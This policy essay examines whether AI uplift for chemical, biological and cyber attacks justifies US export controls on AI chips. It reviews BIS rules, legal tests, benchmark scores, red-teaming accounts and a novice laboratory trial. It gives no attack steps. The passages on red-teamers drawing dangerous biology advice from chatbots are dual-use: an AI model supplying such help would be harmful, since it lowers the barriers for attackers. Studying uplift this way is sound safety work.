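# Whether AI's chemical, biological and cyber capabilities justify export controls on computing power

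## What is restricted and how the argument runs

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips that companies use to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, which mainly target China. One of several reasons officials have given for them is that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could help people build chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Supporters see this danger as a reason to restrict who can get the chips. Critics doubt that withholding chips reduces the danger much, or think the restrictions do too much harm because the same models also help with medicine and other science.

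### The basic terms

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications at once. The H200, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, is a typical one. Developers connect thousands of these chips into a cluster to train a model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes how a model is trained. The developer feeds data through the model, and an algorithm scores the output and then adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called model weights, to make the next output slightly better. Before training, the model's output is close to nonsense. Whatever ability it gains is stored in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and can more easily remove the developer's safeguards. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer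 of a closed model keeps the weights private and usually sells access over the internet.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, so it measures an amount of work. US rules instead rate a chip by its speed, using total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. Multiplying by bit length stops a seller from changing the score by quoting a different precision. The H200 does about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP stays about the same.

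The strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that. They also apply to chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. TPP does not account for memory, which matters a great deal for AI work, and BIS has since set separate limits on memory.

TPP adds up across chips, so it can also measure clusters. Forty thousand H200s total about 633 million TPP. At their full rated speed, they would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, a number that recurs in the rules. Real training runs get perhaps 40 per cent of the rated speed, so the same work would take about ten weeks.

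An export licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction. BIS publishes in advance whether it will review applications with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban. Factories outside the United States make many of these chips, so BIS also claims authority over foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, software or tools. "Compute controls" is a convenient name for all the restrictions on the chips, on servers that contain them and on remote use of them.

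### The rules in order

- October 2022: BIS required a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain machines for making them. It added Macau three months later.
- October 2023: with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials redrew the technical thresholds and extended the licence requirement to more countries. From 17 November it also applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5, wherever the company operated. D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
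- December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, and more chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule, the *Framework* cited above, made the licence requirement worldwide and put model weights under control.
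- 13 May 2025: in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the new administration told its enforcement staff to ignore that rule, two days before companies had to start complying.
- 15 January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions.
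- 31 May 2026: in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), officials confirmed that the 2023 requirement for D:5 companies operating abroad had survived the Diffusion Rule's suspension.
- 19 November 2026: a rule on remote access took effect. It covers data centres that rent substantial computing power to D:5 companies and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule.

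### What the rules give as their purpose

The first controls rested on what the Chinese state might do with computing power. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restated the case, saying that China could use the chips to modernise its armed forces, improve the calculations behind weapons design and testing, and monitor its own population. The concern about weapons of mass destruction (WMD) was that better computers would help a government's own weapons programme, and nobody was yet discussing chatbots that could coach an amateur.

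The emphasis was much the same a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said in its companion rule on chipmaking equipment that it aimed to restrict China's military modernisation and degrade the country's ability to violate human rights. It presented AI mainly as a way for commanders to plan and decide faster and more accurately, and as a component of electronic warfare. According to BIS's later account, the same rule also listed "cyberweapons" among the technologies that advanced chips could further, along with others such as autonomous weapons and hypersonics.

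The wording that matters most for the argument about AI capabilities dates from December 2024. Explaining new limits on memory, officials wrote that advanced AI applications can "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop WMD" and support powerful offensive cyber operations. The equipment half of the same rule still cited China's military modernisation and its WMD programmes. The rule therefore covered two dangers, that a state would gain better tools and that an untrained person would get help from a model.

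Six weeks later, in the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave almost the same list, citing the February 2024 threat assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. It also cited an April 2024 report in which the Department of Homeland Security concluded that AI may lower barriers for both states and non-state groups. The bureau said that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply protocols and troubleshooting to people who lack the expertise, and that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could conduct advanced cyberattacks.

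These are official judgements about what could happen, and BIS cited no measurement of how much more people achieve with a model than without one. In January 2025 it wrote that existing models had shown "concerning capabilities" and forecast that those trained on 10^26 operations would significantly reduce the barriers. Models have since advanced far enough for anyone to check that forecast.

Later documents said less about these dangers. The announcement of May 2025 dealt with innovation, regulatory burden and relations with allies, though Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), promised to keep the technology from adversaries. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), issued the same day, said that access to chips for training AI models could enable WMD and military-intelligence uses in D:5 countries.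 The preamble to the January 2026 change mentions neither WMD nor cyber operations. The change's stated purpose is to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and several of its conditions protect supply to American customers. The guidance of May 2026 is a legal clarification and mentions no dangers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the remote-access rule is meant to stop customers from getting round existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. (US official documents have used "Super Intelligence", or SI, to mean AI since autumn 2026.) Derek Johnson's news report *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes a passage of the rule about undermining the ability of companies from countries of concern to "train advanced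 SI models". The link Johnson draws between the rule and fears about hacking and bioweapons is his own interpretation.

The fullest official statement of the WMD and cyber case is in a rule that never took effect and that the government has now mostly removed. The 2024 memory controls rely on a shorter version. The case could still be sound, since a reason can justify a policy even if the officials now in charge rarely mention it. But it would be a mistake to read the present controls as simply an anti-bioweapon measure, because officials have mostly described them as something else.

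### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the Diffusion Rule, BIS tried to build a system of controls around the capabilities of frontier models. Earlier rules had targeted small numbers of chips reaching particular countries. The Diffusion Rule covered large clusters anywhere, on the theory that a dangerous model could be trained in or leaked from a cluster in a third country. BIS therefore created two controls, one on chips and one on model weights.

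The rule required a licence to export chips to any destination and divided destinations into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could keep buying almost freely if the buyer certified that it would follow certain conditions. Applications for D:5 countries and Macau still faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including large ones friendly to Washington, faced a cap on how much they could buy.

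A single buyer in one of these countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H200s, without a licence. Above that, BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, roughly 50,000 H200s, and would then refuse them. BIS could double a country's allocation if its government gave security assurances.

Companies that passed an intensive vetting process could hold much more computing power. Each was allowed 633 million TPP per country at the start of 2025, equal to the 40,000 H200s in the earlier example, rising to the equivalent of about 320,000 H200s in 2027. BIS chose these caps to keep such clusters about twelve months, or one generation, behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. Vetted companies from the United States and the allied group were exempt from these caps, but they had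 to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power inside that group and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep half in the United States.

The weights control applied to closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with a presumption of denial for destinations outside the allied group. An exception let companies from the United States and allied countries that met specified security standards store their weights elsewhere, except in D:5 countries or Macau. Because BIS claimed authority over anything made with controlled chips, the control also covered closed models that foreign companies had trained abroad.

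BIS defended its strict controls on model weights by arguing that a leak is permanent. Inspectors can count chips, but a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights could keep all of the model's abilities and pass on copies. BIS based the threshold on training compute, which officials called a "reasonable proxy" for performance, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were already on servers around the world, so controlling them would have achieved nothing.

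The rule did not restrict open-weight models. BIS knew of none trained above the threshold, judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models, and decided that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because nobody would have reason to steal a model when they could download a better one. It placed no new restriction on using frontier models over the internet. A customer in a country with rationed access to chips could therefore use the strongest American model as long as its weights stayed somewhere secure, and the developer's own safeguards would have to deal with misuse.

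### The argument as premises

Nobody in government has set the argument out step by step. Put together from the official texts, it needs six premises.

1. Frontier models add materially to the risk of chemical, biological or cyber attack. "Materially" has to mean in comparison with the other means people have, such as textbooks, search engines, colleagues and older software. The usual word for the difference is uplift. A model can answer dangerous questions very well and still provide little of it, if the answers were easy to find or if the hard part lies in the laboratory.

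2. This ability depends on training compute. BIS rested the claim on a general consensus that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". The qualification carries a lot of weight. Designs do not stay fixed, and BIS itself noted that closed developers had found ways to get more capability out of the same computing resources. This is also the point at which advocates compare compute with fissile material, the one scarce ingredient whose control holds up a bomb.

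3. The controls reduce the compute that rivals can use. What counts is the computing power a developer gets to work with from every source, and chips shipped directly from the United States are only one of them. BIS conceded in the Diffusion Rule that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and the remote-access rule exists because renting had opened another route.

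4. The resulting delay is useful. Controls of this kind can slow a follower, and hardly anyone claims that they stop one for good. The Diffusion Rule's own answer was that a staged release gives time to learn what each generation of models can do and to develop protections before it spreads. If nobody uses the time, the same danger simply arrives later.

5. The delay is worth its cost. BIS acknowledged that the same models could speed up drug development, improve climate modelling and widen access to health care and education. Foregone science therefore belongs in the account, along with lost sales and strained relations with the countries that had to accept a ration.

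6. Nothing milder would do. The milder options include better safeguards on the models themselves, tighter security for weights, and defences against particular attacks. By leaving internet access to frontier models open, BIS itself took a milder course for ordinary users.

The argument depends on all six, so confidence in one does not make up for weakness in another. Suppose models provide serious uplift, but developers can now reach the dangerous level with a tenth of the compute. Even a perfectly enforced chip control might then achieve very little. Or suppose the controls delay Chinese developers by a year, but the delayed models would have added nothing to what terrorists can already do. The delay might still be worth having for military reasons, but that would require a separate argument.

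The people who might misuse AI are also not always the people subject to chip controls. An amateur planning an attack does not buy 40,000 chips, so the controls can affect him only through a company or government that trains a capable model and then lets him get it, by publishing the weights, losing them to thieves or running a service with poor safeguards. Open publication is the clearest case, because published weights cannot be recalled and a chip control could have helped only before training. The controls affect a hostile state more directly, since it can train the model and use it itself. The two cases need separate evidence, because an estimate of uplift to novices is little guide to the danger from a state that already employs weapons scientists and professional hackers.

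### Who holds it and who rejects it

The Biden administration held nearly all of this argument, with the intelligence and homeland security assessments supporting its first premise. The Trump administration has kept the part about denying computing power to rivals and extended it to rented chips, though it mainly cites leadership in AI and the closing of loopholes as its reasons. It rejected the Diffusion Rule's worldwide system of controls, which Kessler called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The Associated Press, in *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025), described the reversal as a response to complaints from the technology industry and other countries.

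Outside government, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued for tight chip controls, chiefly to keep China from gaining a military lead. Jensen Huang, who headed Nvidia until November 2026, called the controls a failure.

Industry has objected since the first rule. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarised 43 comments on its equipment controls. Many commenters shared its aims but thought the controls damaging and ineffective, because foreign firms would design American parts out of their products. Others complained that the United States had acted without its allies, or that existing multilateral agreements were enough. One asked about the loss to global health and environmental research, and BIS replied that its licensing was flexible enough to allow some collaborations. At least one wanted much stricter rules, doubting that the United States could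 know what happened to equipment after it reached China. BIS answered complaints that the controls were too broad by saying that it had taken a "scalpel approach", with the narrowest restrictions that would serve the purpose. Most of these complaints concern the third, fifth and sixth premises, and a critic can make all of them while accepting that the danger is real.

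## What a restriction must show to be proportionate

Courts in many countries use a procedure called proportionality analysis to decide whether a government's purpose justifies a restriction. *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) traces its spread from Germany across Europe and to Canada, South Africa, Israel and the World Trade Organization (WTO). American courts are a partial exception, though they do something similar when they ask whether a law is "narrowly tailored". Few people would argue that buying an AI chip such as the H200 is a constitutional right, but the procedure is also useful outside court as a checklist, and it gives the six premises a usable order.

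### The four steps

A judge first asks whether the government's aim is legitimate. Preventing a biological attack obviously is. Evidence can settle whether the chip controls really have that aim, and the places to look are the wording of the rules, their exemptions and what officials have been willing to trade away.

The next requirement is suitability, which means that the measure must be rationally connected to its aim. Courts apply this test leniently, and a control that delayed one dangerous model by a week might pass. For policy, it is more useful to ask how many fewer people or states can reach a dangerous capability because of the controls, or how much later they reach it. Answering that requires evidence on how far capability depends on computing power, how much computing power restricted buyers still get, and how long the lag is.

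The judge then considers necessity, which means looking for a less restrictive measure that would achieve the same goal. The result depends largely on how officials state that goal. If they want to stop Chinese developers from training models above a certain size, few measures other than chip controls would work. If they want fewer deaths from engineered diseases, screening DNA orders and stocking vaccines are alternatives. A government can pass this step too easily by defining its goal as whatever its chosen measure does, so the judge should compare how well each measure reduces the harm itself.

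Even a measure that works and has no gentler substitute can fail the last step, balance, if it does more damage than it prevents. For export controls on computing power, this step means weighing the attacks they can be expected to avert against lost research, lost sales and strained alliances. Stone Sweet and Mathews stress that the procedure does not determine the outcome. Some of its critics think it lets judges defer too much to governments, and others think it lets judges take over policy.

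### What Congress requires

American export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its policy statement (50 U.S.C. § 4811) lets the government use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and "only to the extent necessary", phrases Congress had already used in the Export Administration Act of 1979. The controls must be necessary either to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US security, or to significantly further US foreign policy. The purposes Congress lists cover both weapons and cyber threats, and include preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, acts of terrorism, threatening military programmes and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

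Other paragraphs can make controls harder to justify. Congress declared that unilateral controls are generally less effective when an item is widely available abroad, and that the government should limit them to protecting specific interests. Officials must also keep evaluating how the controls affect American leadership in science and technology, to avoid damaging it. Congress tied that leadership to American companies' ability to compete in world markets, so exporters can cite the paragraph against a control as easily as officials can cite it in favour. The required balance also covers fewer interests than a judge's would. Officials must consider the American economy, but no paragraph requires them to consider delays in foreign patients' access to a drug.

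Section 4817 sets up a separate process for "emerging and foundational technologies". In the text published by FindLaw, officials must take three things into account:

- how the technology is developing in foreign countries;
- what controls may do to its development in the United States;
- how effective controls are at limiting its spread abroad.

These three questions concern suitability and burden, and all apply directly to AI chips. The process must include a period for public comment. The State Department must also propose each technology to the international export control groups. If a group has not added the technology to its controls after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security still warrants a unilateral control.

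*Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021) found a significant delay in drawing up the list and little clarity about the method, three years after the law passed. BIS can also impose controls without this process. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* that the bureau has always had authority to impose unilateral controls on security or foreign policy grounds. The three factors are therefore a fair standard for judging the chip controls, but not every chip rule had to meet them, and neither section sets a level of proof.

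### The security exception in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, restricts both export bans and discrimination between trading partners. China began a dispute over the chip controls in December 2022. It has never reached a panel, the group of experts who hear a case, and the US Trade Representative's office still lists it as pending.

The American defence would rest on Article XXI, which allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. One covers fissionable materials, which advocates of controls often compare with compute, but that provision does not cover chips. Another covers goods supplied directly or indirectly to a military establishment, and a third covers war "or other emergency in international relations".

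Governments avoided a ruling on these words for seventy years. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) describes a 1949 complaint by Czechoslovakia that American export controls reached far beyond war material and that practically anything could count as "war potential". The complaint got a hostile reception and little explanation.

The first panel ruling came in 2019, after Ukraine challenged Russian limits on goods crossing Russia. Russia argued that nobody could review its security claim, and the United States largely agreed. The panel held that a state may judge for itself what protection is necessary, but that the panel decides whether an emergency exists. The state must also act in good faith, and its measure must at least plausibly protect the interest it names. Russia won, but according to the extract in Global Trade Relations' *Russia – Measures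 Concerning Traffic in Transit*, the panel warned members against "re-labelling trade interests" as security interests. In 2020 Saudi Arabia lost on one point because it could not plausibly connect its fear of terrorism with its refusal to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating a Qatari network's programmes.

The United States then lost two WTO cases in December 2022. One panel found no emergency that justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium (WTO, 2022). Another found none that justified requiring goods from Hong Kong to carry the label "China", according to the case note *United States–Origin Marking Requirement*. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* reports that Washington appealed to a body whose appointments it had blocked.

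Lawyers disagree about what this means for chips. Kim (2025), writing about American chip subsidies, reads the panels as limiting the exception to war or a complete break in relations. Jaffe thinks the defence of the export controls is somewhere between a close call and likely to succeed, and that the United States would do best to argue that the chips supply a military establishment. Reports that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips would support that argument.

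That route suits the argument about China's armed forces much better than the argument about terrorists with a downloaded model, since terrorists are not a military establishment. To justify controls by the threat from terrorists, the United States would probably have to show an emergency, which it has failed to do before.

The United States would prefer that WTO panels not review security restrictions. In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), it asked members to agree on a new interpretation of Article XXI. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) reproduces the key passage, under which a panel would only note that a member had invoked the exception. The Biden administration's version of December 2024 had at least pointed affected countries to a separate claim for rebalancing the loss. The Centre for European Reform (2026) reports that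 the ministerial meeting in Yaoundé, where the United States pressed its agenda, ended in failure.

Even a win under Article XXI would show little about whether a restriction is proportionate. Panels let the state decide whether its measure is necessary, so they do not look for less restrictive measures or weigh the harm the restriction causes.

### Four possible aims

People who defend the controls often move between aims that need different evidence.

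| Aim | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the capability for good | No other chips, cheaper training methods or stolen weights will ever get a rival there | One rival model at the same level |
| Delay it | Rivals arrive later than they would have without the controls, and defenders use the time | A lag no longer than it would have been anyway, or defences that have not improved |
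| Keep a lead | The controls widen the gap between American and rival developers | Lost revenue that slows American developers just as much |
| Gain bargaining power | The other side wants relief and will pay for it | Concessions worth less than the protection given up |

America's lead over China can grow without delaying Chinese developers. Suppose American developers build a model with dangerous biology skills in January 2027 and Chinese developers do so in January 2028. If the Americans get there six months sooner, their lead grows to eighteen months, but a Chinese developer could still publish such a model in January 2028. A military planner may care about the longer lead, but anyone worried about terrorists using a downloaded model should care about when it could be published.

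Bargaining power conflicts with the other aims, because a control is useful in a negotiation only if the government is prepared to lift it. Jaffe describes how, in September 2025, the United States extended its blacklist, the Entity List, to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then agreed to pause the change for a year in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. Washington has also attached a payment to licensed chip sales. Such trades can be sensible, since weapons need minerals too. But officials who trade a control away have weighed the danger against other interests, so they cannot be treating it as unlimited, as talk of catastrophe sometimes implies it is.

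### Four kinds of user

Under section 4817, officials must also consider who will use a technology. For lone actors and small groups, the relevant evidence is how much models help untrained people. Restricting exports to China makes no difference if these actors download an American open-weight model or trick an American chatbot.

Criminal gangs mostly want money, which makes hacking a more likely danger than chemical or biological attacks. They can pay for access to a model or run a published one on far less hardware than it took to train. Records of real attacks are the best evidence here, especially if investigators can tell which models the attackers used and how much those models helped.

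For state intelligence services, the relevant test is whether a model helps experts work faster or do things they could not do before. A government short of chips can also supply its intelligence services and military first and leave companies with fewer. Export controls could therefore cut a country's total computing power considerably while barely reducing the amount available to its intelligence service, unless the service wanted to run AI agents on a very large scale.

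Export controls most directly affect foreign AI laboratories. Few of these laboratories want to attack anyone, and they matter to the weapons argument mainly because they could supply models to people who do. The evidence therefore has to cover how capable their models are and how carefully they handle them. A careful Chinese laboratory could pose less risk of terrorism than a careless one in an allied country with unrestricted access to chips.

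### The charge of pretext

Some critics think the security argument is a pretext for economic competition. *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips to China?* (Wilkins, 2026) argues that Washington wants to protect its economic dominance. It quotes a 2025 congressional report that describes a policy of sustaining American leadership in chips and AI while slowing China's development. It also quotes Senator Chuck Schumer, who called a ban on advanced chips the best tool to "outcompete China". China has made much the same charge at the WTO. The piece is polemical, and its quotations show that rivalry is one motive but not that it is the only one.

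The history of the rules is better evidence for the charge. The warning about non-experts came in December 2024, two years after the original measure, so it can hardly explain why that measure was adopted. Fear of non-experts would also have been a reason to limit open-weight models, which BIS did not restrict even in the Diffusion Rule.

The best reply to the charge of protectionism is that the controls cost American companies money. Protectionists normally keep foreign goods out of the home market, whereas these controls stop American companies from selling abroad. Bonnie Jenkins, a former under secretary of state for arms control, argues in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (The Steady State and Jenkins, 2026) that such controls protect strategic advantages even when that means giving up business.

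This does not quite answer Wilkins, who thinks Washington would sacrifice one company's sales to help the whole economy. But the same chips have both commercial and military uses. In Radio Free Asia's *U.S.-China chip war opens up on new fronts*, the analyst Pranay Kotasthane saw a clear security use for the controls and also thought they were broad enough to slow China's commercial chip industry. A government that sincerely feared Chinese military AI would have to accept that side effect, and might welcome it. Trade panels tolerate such mixed motives. *Separating the Political from the Economic* finds obvious economic motives behind the Russian measures that the 2019 panel accepted.

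Jenkins also argues that relaxing the controls for business reasons weakens the case for having them. It does, but the relaxation is also hard for Wilkins to explain, because a government determined to hold China back would not have made H200 sales possible.

The charge succeeds against the claim that fear of amateur weapon-makers explains the controls, but not against the broader claim that the controls have a genuine security purpose. Mixed motives do not show whether the controls reduce the danger, but they are a good reason to trust independent measurements over official warnings.

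### Precaution and proof

Evidence about rare catastrophes is always scarce. Nobody can run a controlled trial that gives an AI model to some terrorists and withholds it from others, and the proof that sceptics want might come from an attack. Those who favour precaution say that a small chance of a very large harm is enough to justify acting.

An export control is worth its annual cost if that cost is less than the annual chance of an attack, times the harm the attack would cause, times the share of the risk that the control removes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack would cause $1 trillion in harm and the control costs $10 billion a year. If the control removes a tenth of the risk, it breaks even at a 10 per cent annual chance of attack. If it removes a hundredth, it breaks even only if an attack is certain each year. Severe harm can therefore make up for weak evidence that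 an attack is likely, but the case for a control still requires evidence that it works.

Precaution also applies to the costs of controls. Delaying an important vaccine could also be a catastrophe, and just as hard to prove in advance. Reversibility favours acting early, since nobody can recall published weights but officials can loosen a licence rule at any time. Yet controls have lasting effects too, because a country that has built its own chip industry in response will not dismantle it when the rules change.

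Requiring strict proof would rule out almost any action against a new danger, but requiring none would let officials justify any restriction by describing a bad enough scenario, which is roughly what Czechoslovakia complained about. It seems more sensible to require more evidence as the cost and length of the restriction increase. A plausible threat can justify a narrow, temporary control, but a broad one that lasts for years needs measured results. Congress moved partway towards this standard by requiring continuing evaluation. In October 2022 officials had little to measure. Four years later they have test results, shipment records and a series of Chinese models to compare with American ones, so they have much less reason to rely on precaution.

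## How much AI adds to biological and chemical weapons risk

The case for compute controls rests first on the claim that frontier models materially increase the danger of an attack. People usually support this claim with test scores. The best models now do much better than individual virologists on written questions about laboratory virology. Whether that makes an attack more likely depends on what previously stopped people from carrying one out.

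### From a test score to a risk

An attacker has to plan a biological attack, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the agent. Failure at any of these stages usually ends the attempt, so the overall chance of success is roughly the chances of completing each stage multiplied together.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an amateur has a 50 per cent chance of making a workable plan, 20 per cent of getting the materials, 5 per cent of succeeding in the laboratory and 20 per cent of releasing the product effectively. His overall chance is 1 in 1,000. An AI model that made his planning perfect would raise it to 1 in 500. If the model also made him 1.4 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, his chance would be about 1 in 360.

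Now suppose that only 5 per cent of amateurs could have made the plan unaided. Perfect help with planning would then multiply the overall chance of success by twenty, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The model could have the same test score in both cases. To estimate risk from a score, an analyst needs to know which stage the test covers and how often people complete that stage without AI. Nobody has good figures on that rate for real attackers.

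The number of people who try matters just as much. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, says terrorism is rare because most people don't want to commit it. According to the article, those who do rarely have the biological expertise and resources. Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries that AI could give malicious people of average ability the expertise they lack. Successful biological attacks are too rare to estimate from past cases how many such people there are.

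### What each kind of test can show

Knowledge benchmarks are sets of questions with agreed answers. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation in Massachusetts. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, while recent models score between 55 and 61 per cent on their own. Biology novices who could consult a model scored 28 per cent, higher than the experts but only about half the latest models' score. Some of that gap may come from differences between the models, but some probably comes from novices not knowing what to ask or which answer to believe.

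Benchmarks cost little to run and are repeatable, so they are useful for tracking progress from one model to the next, but they become less informative once models pass the human level. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety report issued with a new model), Anthropic calls a score on the virology test notable if it reaches the expert average of 22 per cent. Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, two older models swapped ranks, so gaps of a few points mean little. The company also plans to drop another automated test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work biologically.

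In red-teaming, which is more open-ended, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge its answers. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relays several such accounts from the New York Times. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said a chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

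Red-teaming without a comparison group cannot settle that disagreement. An expert can tell whether an answer is dangerous, but also knows how to elicit it and which parts to ignore, which a novice may not. The expert can only guess how far a novice would have got with a search engine. Red-teaming is better at finding weaknesses in a model's safeguards, since a single dangerous answer proves that one exists.

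In a controlled trial, organisers measure uplift directly by giving one group a model and another group only the internet, then comparing the results. The early trials dealt with planning on paper and found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, reports that OpenAI tested 100 people with GPT-4 and saw at most a mild improvement, too small to distinguish from chance, and that the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans.

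More recent models do better on this kind of work. The same review cites a 2026 study in which novices attempted eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The tasks differ from the earlier ones, so the figures do not show a trend, but it is no longer safe to assume that a chatbot offers only what a search engine would find.

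### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that advantage carries over to physical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

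Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Forecasters had expected 27 per cent of those with AI and 12 per cent of those without it to complete the sequence.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. At the success rates Hong and colleagues observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced the success rate, made no difference or more than doubled it. The estimated probability of at least some benefit was about 86 per cent.

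Other results also suggest that AI helped modestly. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Its members finished one of the easier tasks about six days sooner on average. But people who used the models more did not do better at that task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots do not make a novice many times more capable in the laboratory. It does little to rule out a smaller effect, which could still matter if many people tried. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and specialised tools have improved since. On the other hand, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose materials from a stocked inventory, neither of which an amateur attacker would have.

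All three companies have since released much stronger models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the most important measurement in this debate is more than a year out of date.

### Hands-on skill as a barrier

Sceptics attribute the result to tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot easily write down. A biologist learns this way what healthy cells look like and why an experiment has failed. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology quoted by the Hindustan Times, says that producing a deadly agent is much more complicated than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. If he is right, improving AI's written answers will not help an amateur much.

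Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a different explanation. Their team from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, focusing on one task. They found from the notebooks that many of the 56 people in the AI group who had asked for the right materials had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started the practical work with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. The original count had measured the 12 successes against all 56 people, a rate of 21 per cent, which made practical skill seem to be the obstacle.

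So wrong advice accounts for part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. But the 41 per cent is probably an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly despite poor advice may also have been better at laboratory work. The others might not have done as well even if they had been given the right answer.

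Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, so it is unwise to rely on an attacker's inexperience. They wrote it with other SecureBio scientists, who together have about sixty years of laboratory experience. One trial result supports them. Experts had expected beginners to find growing cells hard because so much of it is learned by watching and doing, yet 55 per cent of the people without AI managed it. The later tasks support Imperiale, since very few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

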